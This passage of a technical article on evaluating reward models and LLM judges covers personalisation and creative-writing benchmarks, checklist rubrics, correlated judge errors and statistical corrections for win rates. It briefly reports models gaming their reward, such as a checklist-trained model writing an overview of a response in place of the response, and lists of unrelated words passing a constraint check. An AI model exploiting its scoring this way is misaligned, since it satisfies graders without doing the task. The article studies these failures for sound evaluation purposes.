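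The paper emphasises large swings between genres, with accuracies from 18.2 to 81.8 per cent, but some of these figures are based on very few pairs. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category has only 11 pairs and a margin of error of about 30 points. The results for English scripts are more informative, although that category also seems small, at about 23 pairs. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50 per cent on it, so they shared a preference that differed from the annotators'.

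These accuracies have a practical meaning for the team with the 1,000 creative prompts. Suppose that model A really is more creative on 60 per cent of prompts, that a judge's errors affect both models equally, and that the differences are as subtle as those in WritingPreferenceBench. At 53.1 per cent accuracy, the score of the Skywork 8B model, A's expected win rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.531 + 0.4 \times 0.469 = 0.506.$$

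The team would need about 25,000 prompts to rule out a tie. At 81.8 per cent accuracy, A's expected win rate is 56.4 per cent and fewer than 250 prompts would be enough. ArmoRM was not among the models tested, so its accuracy within this range is unknown.

### Personalized RewardBench

Tests of writing measure agreement with a panel's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. It builds on LaMP-QA, a question-answering dataset that links each question to the user's earlier posts and to a rubric of about five points that this user wants the answer to cover.

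For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. This produced 2,830 pairs, each for a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. Five annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. Responses they found unsatisfactory were rewritten based on their criticisms.

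In the main test, the reward models received the question and the responses but nothing about the user. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the strongest judges and one of the weakest:

| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
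| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |

Gemini's accuracy across all the pairs was about 75 per cent. Its accuracy on lifestyle questions, 75.94 per cent, is the highest the paper reports.

Judges with no information about the user can beat chance because personal preferences overlap with common ones. For example, one rubric calls for advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen response encourages the user to have an open, structured conversation, while the rejected one turns to technical matters. Most people would probably prefer the chosen response, so a reward model can rank this pair correctly.

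When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the true rubrics, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. They treat the gap of more than 20 points as room for improvement. The rubric was enough to tell the responses apart, which is unsurprising because the same model wrote them from that rubric. The result doesn't establish that anyone could work out the rubric from a user's earlier posts, so the achievable gain may be much smaller.

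Adding the earlier posts directly to a reward model's input made it less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to ordinary reward models being trained on prompts and responses, not to infer what a user currently wants from old questions. They trained a separate language model, called a planner, to predict the rubric from the question and the posts. Giving reward models the predicted rubric restored the lost accuracy and often made them more accurate than they were with no user information.

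An evaluator could try the same approach with ArmoRM by stating the user's inferred preference in the prompt. ArmoRM can then score the same response differently for two users, so the limit of 60 per cent no longer applies. ArmoRM's accuracy would depend on how accurately the planner infers preferences and on whether the added text changes its scores.

Training the reward model itself on user profiles gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues tried five training methods in the three subject areas. With an 8B base model, adding profiles improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, by up to 7.4 points. With a 3B base model, adding profiles helped in only five of the 15 cases, and the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on lifestyle questions fell from 71.2 per cent to 68.6.

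### Whether the pairs differ only in personal fit

Ma and colleagues state that the chosen and rejected responses are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The average ratings from their own annotators support a weaker claim:

| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
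| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the personal rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The largest difference by far is in personal fit, at about 3.4 points. But the rejected responses also score 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, and they score lower on factuality and relevance in every subject area.

A small average difference in helpfulness can greatly affect accuracy in a pairwise test. Suppose the chosen response is noticeably more helpful in 40 per cent of pairs and equally helpful in the rest. A judge that recognises only general helpfulness would get the 40 per cent right and guess correctly on half of the remainder, for an accuracy of 70 per cent, which is about what many of the tested reward models scored.

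General quality is unlikely to explain everything, because the gap in helpfulness is wider for arts questions (0.50) than for lifestyle questions (0.40), yet 16 of the 17 off-the-shelf judges were less accurate on arts. Ma and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on function words, such as "the" and "of". It identified the chosen response 61 to 65 per cent of the time, so the two kinds of response differ somewhat in style. When another language model paraphrased all the responses, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points, which suggests that exact wording mattered little. However, some of the accuracies reported before paraphrasing do not match the main results. The Skywork 8B model averages 62.0 per cent in one and 68.5 per cent in the other.

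### A correlation from six reward models

Ma and colleagues also claim that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six conventional reward models both to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to train that model with reinforcement learning. An LLM judge with access to the true rubrics graded the results.

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was low, at 0.26 for choosing responses and 0.37 for training. Both figures come from only six models, and a random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33 per cent of the time and at least 0.37 about 25 per cent of the time. An older benchmark of personal preferences gave correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few to show that the new benchmark is better.

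The paper calls the rankings statistically robust because each accuracy figure is based on about 1,000 pairs. That many pairs makes each reward model's accuracy estimate fairly precise, but the strength of the evidence for a relation between accuracy and usefulness depends on the number of models compared, which is six.

Accuracy did not consistently match usefulness in the individual results either. InternLM2-7B-Reward was the most accurate of the six and the most useful. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward was the least accurate by more than 11 points, yet it came second in both practical tests. InternLM2-20B-Reward came last in both, and training with it lowered the average grade on arts questions from 0.12 to 0.01. Ma and colleagues trained without any penalty for moving away from the original model, so overoptimisation may have affected these results.

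### Learning a user's taste from past choices

The older benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, has a confusingly similar name. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built it from real choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM. They required at least five pairs per user, and half the users had no more than 7 pairs in the Arena data or 22 in PRISM. They kept questions that left room for personal taste and pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. Such pairs are hard to judge, but users might still agree on them.

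SynthesizeMe turns a user's past choices into a prompt. A language model tries to predict and explain each choice, and the program discards explanations that came with a wrong prediction. SynthesizeMe uses the rest to write a persona, a short description of what the user seems to like. It then picks the past choices that best help predict the user's other choices and adds them to the persona.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, this raised accuracy from 53.7 to 61.6 per cent on the Arena users and from 52.8 to 55.2 per cent on the PRISM users. In a separate test with a 70B judge on the Arena data, each extra past choice added about 0.8 points, and five were enough to beat the judge without a persona. On PRISM, the 70B judge was more accurate with a selection of the participant's past choices (57.8 per cent) than with demographic details such as age and country (53.9 per cent).

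However, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no information about individual users did better than any of the prompted Llama judges. Ryan and colleagues trained it on thousands of choices from the same two populations, and the 8B version reached 68.3 per cent on the Arena users and 64.3 on the PRISM users. Adding personas and past choices changed these figures to 69.7 and 62.7, well within the margins of error. On these data, training on the population's choices helped more than adding the available information about each person.

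The personas are only loosely tied to their users, and much of what they contain would fit almost anyone. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. A second language model compared these statements with personas from the 70B model and judged 56.1 per cent of the correct pairings to be strong matches, versus 46 to 47 per cent of random pairings.

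P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model trained to write a persona and a weighted rubric for each question before it scores the responses. It needs a sample of the user's past choices and can also use preferences the user has stated. The rubric can change with the question, so for the same user, the model may reward brevity in one setting and expressiveness in another.

P-GenRM can also write 16 rubrics for the same user, add eight based on the choices of similar users, and average the scores. The results for the 8B models on PersonalRewardBench were:

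| Reward model | Information about the user | Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with SynthesizeMe | Past choices | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | Past choices, stated wishes if available | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM with 24 rubrics | The same, plus choices of similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The ordinary version of P-GenRM beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.5 points on the Arena users and 2.0 on the PRISM users. Both leads are about twice their standard errors or a little more, so they are probably real. The version with 24 rubrics has a clearer lead.

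Similar users are a poor substitute for the user's own history. When P-GenRM relied only on eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9 and 57.7 per cent, below that of the Bradley-Terry model. To check whether P-GenRM is less accurate for users with unusual tastes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the PRISM data into groups of 18 to 930 examples with similar preferences. Accuracy averaged 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally, almost the same as the overall 65.3. This is only partial evidence that P-GenRM works as well for minorities as for the majority, because accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58 to 75 per cent and the groups were based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of users.

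### Learning a user's style from one text

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs much less information and has much higher reported accuracy. The model was trained to read a single text by a user, reason about its style, and score how well two other texts match it. The 7B version was right 93.8 per cent of the time on news articles and 94.6 per cent on a collection of emails, essays and similar writing. It reached 92.3 per cent on kinds of writing that were not in its training data, such as blogs and chat logs. Providing three sample texts instead of one added at most half a percentage point.

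Conventional reward models scored only 63 to 69 per cent on these tests. The special training greatly improved a small 7B model, which had scored between 72 and 78 per cent beforehand. But Llama-3.1-70B scored about 94 per cent on all three tests without it. An evaluator with access to a large general model may therefore not need a dedicated one for this task.

These figures are not comparable with the scores in the 60s and 70s on PersonalRewardBench, because Li and colleagues built the pairs from authorship instead of asking users which text they preferred. The "preferred" text is by the same author or is a lightly altered version of the author's writing, and the other is by a different author or a language model. The standard test also covers only five authors, so its 334 pairs give limited evidence about new people.

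Matching an author's style is a sensible goal for a program that drafts someone's emails, but that style is much less useful for predicting which answers the person would like to receive. Someone who writes long, rambling messages may still want short replies, and PersRM-R1 would score a rambling reply above a short one.

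## Checking the metric when no preference dataset fits

The team with the 1,000 creative prompts has no targeted preference dataset, but it can still test whether ArmoRM is suitable for scoring creativity. The quickest tests take an afternoon and need only a few dozen written examples. The most convincing test needs people to compare a few hundred pairs of responses. It makes sense to start with the quick tests, because a reward model that fails them isn't worth testing further.

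### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in the property the evaluator wants to measure. For the teapot, a plain response might be "This blue teapot holds one litre and has a bamboo handle." A more creative one is "A litre of tea sleeps in blue under a bamboo handle." Both have 11 words and mention the same features, so length and content can't explain a difference in score.

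The evaluator writes about 50 such pairs, scores them, and counts how often the creative response wins. A judge guessing at random would get 33 or more right less than 2 per cent of the time. The evaluator can also test changes that should not affect the score, such as adding a heading to one response. If a heading raises the score by 0.03 and creativity raises it by only 0.02, formatting could easily decide the comparison between the two models.

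A second test changes the wish and leaves the responses alone. Suppose ArmoRM's instruction-following head gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Prompt asks for a creative description | Prompt asks for a plain description |
|---|---|---|
| Creative response | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Plain response | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Difference | 0.07 | −0.08 |

The head prefers whichever response fits the wish. The evaluator can summarise this in one number, where $c$ and $p$ are the prompts with the creative and the plain wish, and $y_c$ and $y_p$ are the two responses:

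$$D = \big[r(c, y_c) - r(c, y_p)\big] - \big[r(p, y_c) - r(p, y_p)\big]$$

Here $D$ is 0.15. A reward model that scored creative writing higher regardless of the instruction would give the creative response a similar lead in both columns, and $D$ would be close to zero.

If the test prompts contain many different wishes, the evaluator can shuffle the wishes between prompts and score the same responses again, and the average score should fall. The team's prompts all contain the same wish, so shuffling would change nothing and the team would have to substitute an opposite wish. A fall in the average is harder to interpret than $D$, because the wording of a wish can change scores by itself, as it did for the Base answers in the Amulet study.

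Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. ArmoRM did far worse on the IFEval pairs than on LLMBar's natural pairs, so doing well on clear, hand-written differences wouldn't show that it can detect the smaller differences between two versions of a model.

### Constraints that a script can check

A short program can check some instructions without a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of these instructions, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. It has 541 prompts, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), and each contains one or more of these instructions.

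IFEval no longer separates good models well. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed a top score of 95.0 per cent among open models in June 2026. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints and about 300 prompts based on unreleased requests from real users. One constraint asks for twice as many statements as questions. When IFBench came out in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent.

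Scores have risen considerably since then. Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 each. With about 300 prompts, the margin of error is around 4 points, which is too large to rank these three reliably.

Differences between developers are much larger. In May 2026 Ai2, which created IFBench, reported scores of 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9 for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3 to 58.6 for three leading Claude models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, scored the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. An evaluator who cares whether models follow precise constraints should therefore measure that directly.

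These benchmarks leave out anything a program cannot verify, including tone, creativity and usefulness. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can pass the check with a list of unrelated words. When they trained an 8B model to pass such checks, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

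The team can still use a script to test ArmoRM on its own prompts. It adds an 80-word limit to each prompt, collects responses from both models, and keeps the prompts where exactly one response meets the limit. Each of these provides a labelled pair without human labelling. If the instruction-following head scores the compliant response higher only about half the time, it is not taking account of the limit. In the final comparison, the team should use the script to check such constraints and the reward model to score the remaining instructions.

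### Checklists and rubrics

No script can recognise a creative description, but an LLM judge can answer narrower questions, such as whether the description contains an image that suits this particular teapot, whether it avoids stock phrases like "perfect for any occasion", and whether it mentions the bamboo handle. Anyone on the team can read these questions and object to them, which isn't possible with the 4,096 weights of an ArmoRM head.

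In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) automated this for 130,000 prompts from real users. Four models of different sizes answered each prompt, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the answers and listed the ways a response could fail. It phrased each item as a yes/no question and gave it an importance weight $w_k$ between 0 and 100. When the researchers compared checklists for 50 prompts by hand, they preferred the ones made this way 56 per cent of the time and the ones written from the prompt alone 38 per cent.

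The 72B model then scored each response from 0 to 100 on each item, 25 times over, and the program took the average. If a script could check the item, the program averaged the script's verdict, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. The final score is the weighted average of the item scores $s_k$:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Averaging the script's score with the judge's is a doubtful choice for evaluation. If an 85-word response to an item with an 80-word limit gets 0 from the script and a mistaken 90 from the judge, the item score is 45, even though the response broke the limit. An evaluator can use the script's score alone when the script tests exactly what the item requires.

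Scripts can also miss obvious faults. One task was to translate a greeting into Spanish. The script gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages, and so did the 72B model when asked for a single overall score. With the checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

The main experiment compared judges by training on their choices. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses, a judge picked the better one, and the researchers trained the model on the pairs with the clearest differences:

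| Judge that chose the responses | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, constraints met | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 33.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 37.6 |
| 72B model, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 28.8 |
| 72B model with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test constraints, including those on content and style. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both used the same 72B judge and differed only in the checklist. ArmoRM has about a ninth as many parameters as that judge, yet it came within a point of the checklists on InFoBench. The title also overstates the result for general chat, where the model trained with a 27B Skywork reward model did best, scoring 44.8 on AlpacaEval.

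A judge's success in training is only indirect evidence that it works for evaluation. On RewardBench, the checklist judge beat ArmoRM on Chat Hard by 80.7 to 76.8, but lost on Chat, Safety and Reasoning. It trailed most on Safety, where it scored 71.4, as expected for a judge that measures only instruction following.

The checklist judge is slow. Scoring the full set took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. At that rate, the team's 1,000 pairs would take roughly 45 minutes. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but made results on FollowBench less consistent.

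Models can also learn to exploit checklists. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They therefore added an item to every checklist to check whether the response directly addresses the request. An evaluator should include a similar item, especially if either model was trained on checklist scores.

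Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Rubric-ARM, a system of two models based on Qwen3-8B. One reads the prompt and writes a rubric, and the other uses the rubric to pick the better of two responses. Training rewards verdicts that match known preferences and updates one model at a time, alternating between the two. This requires preference data, but Xu and colleagues used a general dataset, so a team without targeted data could try the trained system.

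One test prompt describes the horrors of armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Of two other judges, one gave a confused answer with no verdict, and the other chose a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars, and that criterion decided its verdict.

The results in per cent on three tests of instruction following were:

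| Judge | IFEval pairs from PPE | RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | RewardBench 2, Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and apply a rubric | 53.8 | 21.9 | 56.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 70.8 | 41.9 | 89.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority of five votes | 72.0 | 46.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | 57.5 | 84.1 |

On the IFEval pairs, Rubric-ARM did much better than ArmoRM (58) and the best conventional reward model in the original PPE study (64). The low score in the first row shows that asking a small model for a rubric isn't enough, because the model also has to apply it reliably. On precise instruction following, however, the conventional Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 66.3 in Malik and colleagues' tests, well above Rubric-ARM.

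For creative work, the most relevant result is Rubric-ARM's 63.2 per cent accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench. Xu and colleagues also tested RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B there and got 59.8 per cent, whereas Ying and colleagues had reported 81.8 per cent for the same model in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese. Accuracy on creative writing may therefore depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up the judge. The team should check any judge on its own prompts before relying on a published figure.

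### A second judge

Evaluators often support a reward model's scores with a second judge, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The two judges in that study are related, since the instruction-following head was trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4o is a later model from the same developer. The same agreement with human readers would be much stronger evidence.

Judges from different developers share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the errors of nine judges on about 1,000 items of a classification task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

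$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap on preference data. Ten judges built on open models provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and 3.4 on UltraFeedback. A unanimous verdict from all ten provided no more evidence than that. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors, so a judge from another developer isn't automatically independent.

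These studies tested panels of judges on other tasks, and the overlap between ArmoRM and GPT-4o on creativity could be smaller or larger. An example shows why it matters. Suppose two judges each pick the better response 75 per cent of the time:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% of pairs | 65% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| They disagree | 38% | 20% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 90% | 81% |

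The judges with overlapping errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The correlation between their errors is 0.47. To estimate this correlation, an evaluator needs some pairs that people have labeled with the right answer.

A second judge also doesn't double the sample size. If both judge the team's 1,000 prompts, a confidence interval that treats the 2,000 verdicts as independent will be too narrow.

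### A small human-labelled sample

Checking whether ArmoRM's standard of creativity matches that of human readers requires human judgments. The team could draw 200 more prompts of the same kind, collect a response from each model, and show both to readers in random order without naming the models. The team should ask readers which description is more creative, because asking which is better would measure something else.

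Suppose ArmoRM agrees with the readers on 150 of the 200 pairs. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6 points either way. Halving the margin to 3 points takes four times as many pairs, about 800.

Since overall accuracy can hide errors that favour one model, the team should also calculate accuracy separately for the pairs each model won. Let $a$ be the share of pairs ArmoRM gets right when readers prefer model A, and $b$ the share it gets right when they prefer model B. If A's true win rate is $w$, ArmoRM will report a win rate $q$ that combines A's correctly recognised wins with B's wins that ArmoRM wrongly gave to A:

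$$q = wa + (1 - w)(1 - b)$$

Solving for $w$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$w = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Suppose ArmoRM scores A higher than B on 40 per cent of the original 1,000 prompts. In the labelled sample, readers prefer A on 120 pairs, and ArmoRM scores A higher on 72 of them, so $a = 0.6$. Readers prefer B on the other 80, and ArmoRM scores B higher on 72 of those, so $b = 0.9$. A's corrected win rate is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$, which makes A the better model rather than B.

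*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses the same problem for judges that mark single responses as correct or incorrect. It shows that the raw share of responses marked correct is generally biased, and it estimates the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect responses separately, using a set of responses that people have also marked.

The correction widens the margin of error, because $a$ and $b$ are uncertain too. In this example, the corrected 60 per cent has a margin of about 13 points, so the team can't rule out that B is better. The readers' own verdicts, 120 out of 200, give the same 60 per cent with a margin of only 7 points. With a random sample of this size, the team would do better to report the human result instead of the corrected one.

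The correction is more useful when the labelled pairs are not a random sample. For instance, a team might have chosen equal numbers of pairs that each model won. The readers' verdicts then can't be used to estimate the overall win rate, but $a$ and $b$ can still be valid.

Prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods for combining a few human labels with many automatic ones, avoids the choice between the two. It starts from the human result and adjusts it for how the sample differs from the full set:

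$$\hat{w} = h + \lambda\,(q - q_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $h$ is A's win rate according to the readers, $q_{\text{lab}}$ is its win rate according to ArmoRM on the same 200 pairs, and $\lambda$ sets how much to trust ArmoRM. If $h$ is 62 per cent, and ArmoRM puts A's win rate at 42 per cent on those pairs but 40 per cent on the full set, the sample probably favoured A slightly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate falls to 61 per cent.

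How much this helps depends on how accurate the judge is. With the accuracy rates above, the margin shrinks from about 6.8 points to 6.1, the same as the team would get from 250 human verdicts without ArmoRM. Trusting the judge fully ($\lambda = 1$) would widen the margin to 7.4. If the judge were right 90 per cent of the time for both models, the 200 human verdicts would give a smaller margin than 400 would without a judge.

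The team also has to measure $a$ and $b$ on the two models it is comparing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against borrowing accuracy rates from other models without justification. Suppose the team took 0.75 for both rates from an earlier project. The corrected win rate would be $(0.40 + 0.75 - 1)/0.50 = 0.30$, which is further from the true 0.60 than the raw 0.40. The paper adds that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the wrong one appear to win.

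A poor judge makes the correction useless. If ArmoRM were right 53 per cent of the time for both models, about the Skywork 8B model's accuracy on English creative writing, the denominator would be 0.06. Dividing by it would turn a 3-point margin in ArmoRM's raw win rate into one of about 50 points.

For personal preferences, the labels have to come from the users. A panel can judge which description of a teapot is more creative, but not which one a particular customer would want. A rubric that a model infers from that customer's history is still a guess until the customer has chosen between some responses. With twenty choices from one user, an accuracy of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points, so a team can estimate average accuracy across many users but can't say much about any one of them. Choices by the same user tend to be similar, so 200 users with one choice each are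 more informative than 20 users with ten.

### Training a reward model on synthetic labels

If ArmoRM fails these checks and an LLM judge is too slow for the number of responses, the team can train its own reward model on labels that no person supplied. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, did this for constraints that scripts cannot verify. They added up to five constraints to an instruction one at a time and had a language model answer at each step. The answer written with constraint $c_k$, called $o_k$, counts as satisfying it, and the previous answer, $o_{k-1}$, counts as violating it. A classifier $f$ then learns to estimate the chance that a response satisfies a constraint:

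$$L = -\sum_k \Big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

Ren and colleagues trained the classifier on 14,058 examples. Three students ranked the responses in 50 groups of five, and about 97 per cent of the pairs matched the order the labels implied. The team could use the same method to produce controlled pairs with little effort, although responses written on request may also differ in length and content.

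The researchers then compared several judges' rankings with human rankings of responses that satisfied different numbers of constraints. The table gives Kendall's tau:

| Judge | Four constraints | Five constraints | Time with four constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, an LLM judge that checks each constraint | 0.78 | 0.75 | 25.3 s |
| Classifier trained on synthetic labels (7B) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.2 s |
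| Bradley-Terry reward model (7B) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.3 s |

The classifier is less accurate than the LLM judge but more than 100 times faster. It makes sense for scoring millions of responses, but little sense for the team's 2,000.

Synthetic labels record what the generating model was asked to do, even when it did something else. If that model responds to requests for creativity by adding adjectives, the classifier will learn to reward adjectives. Testing the classifier on more synthetic pairs would not expose the mistake, because their labels would have the same flaw. The students' agreement covers many kinds of constraint together, so it doesn't show how well the labels work for creativity alone.

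The classifier also takes only the response and the constraint as input, so it could give full marks to a creative description of a kettle when the user had asked about a teapot. The evaluator needs a separate check that the response answers the request. The training responses should come from a third model, since a classifier trained on model A's responses may favour A's style. The team still needs the 200 human-judged pairs, whatever the source of the labels.

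### What to report

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a checklist for reporting results from LLM judges, most of which applies equally to reward models. Adapted to a comparison like the team's, a report should disclose:

- the exact reward model and which output supplied the score, including any verbosity correction
- the full text that the reward model received as the prompt, and whether it contained the wish
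- any use of the same reward model, or of the ratings behind it, to train, tune or select either model
- the number of prompts, how the team chose them, and how many responses from each model hit the token limit
- the average difference and the win rate, with intervals and a statement of which sources of error the intervals cover
- results on controlled pairs, and the comparison with and without an adjustment for length
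- the size of the human-labelled sample, who judged it, what question they answered and how often they agreed
- the judge's accuracy on the pairs each model won, with intervals
- whether the headline figure is raw or corrected, and by what method
- what a second judge has in common with the first, such as a base model or a source of ratings
- any other outputs, prompts or analyses that the team tried
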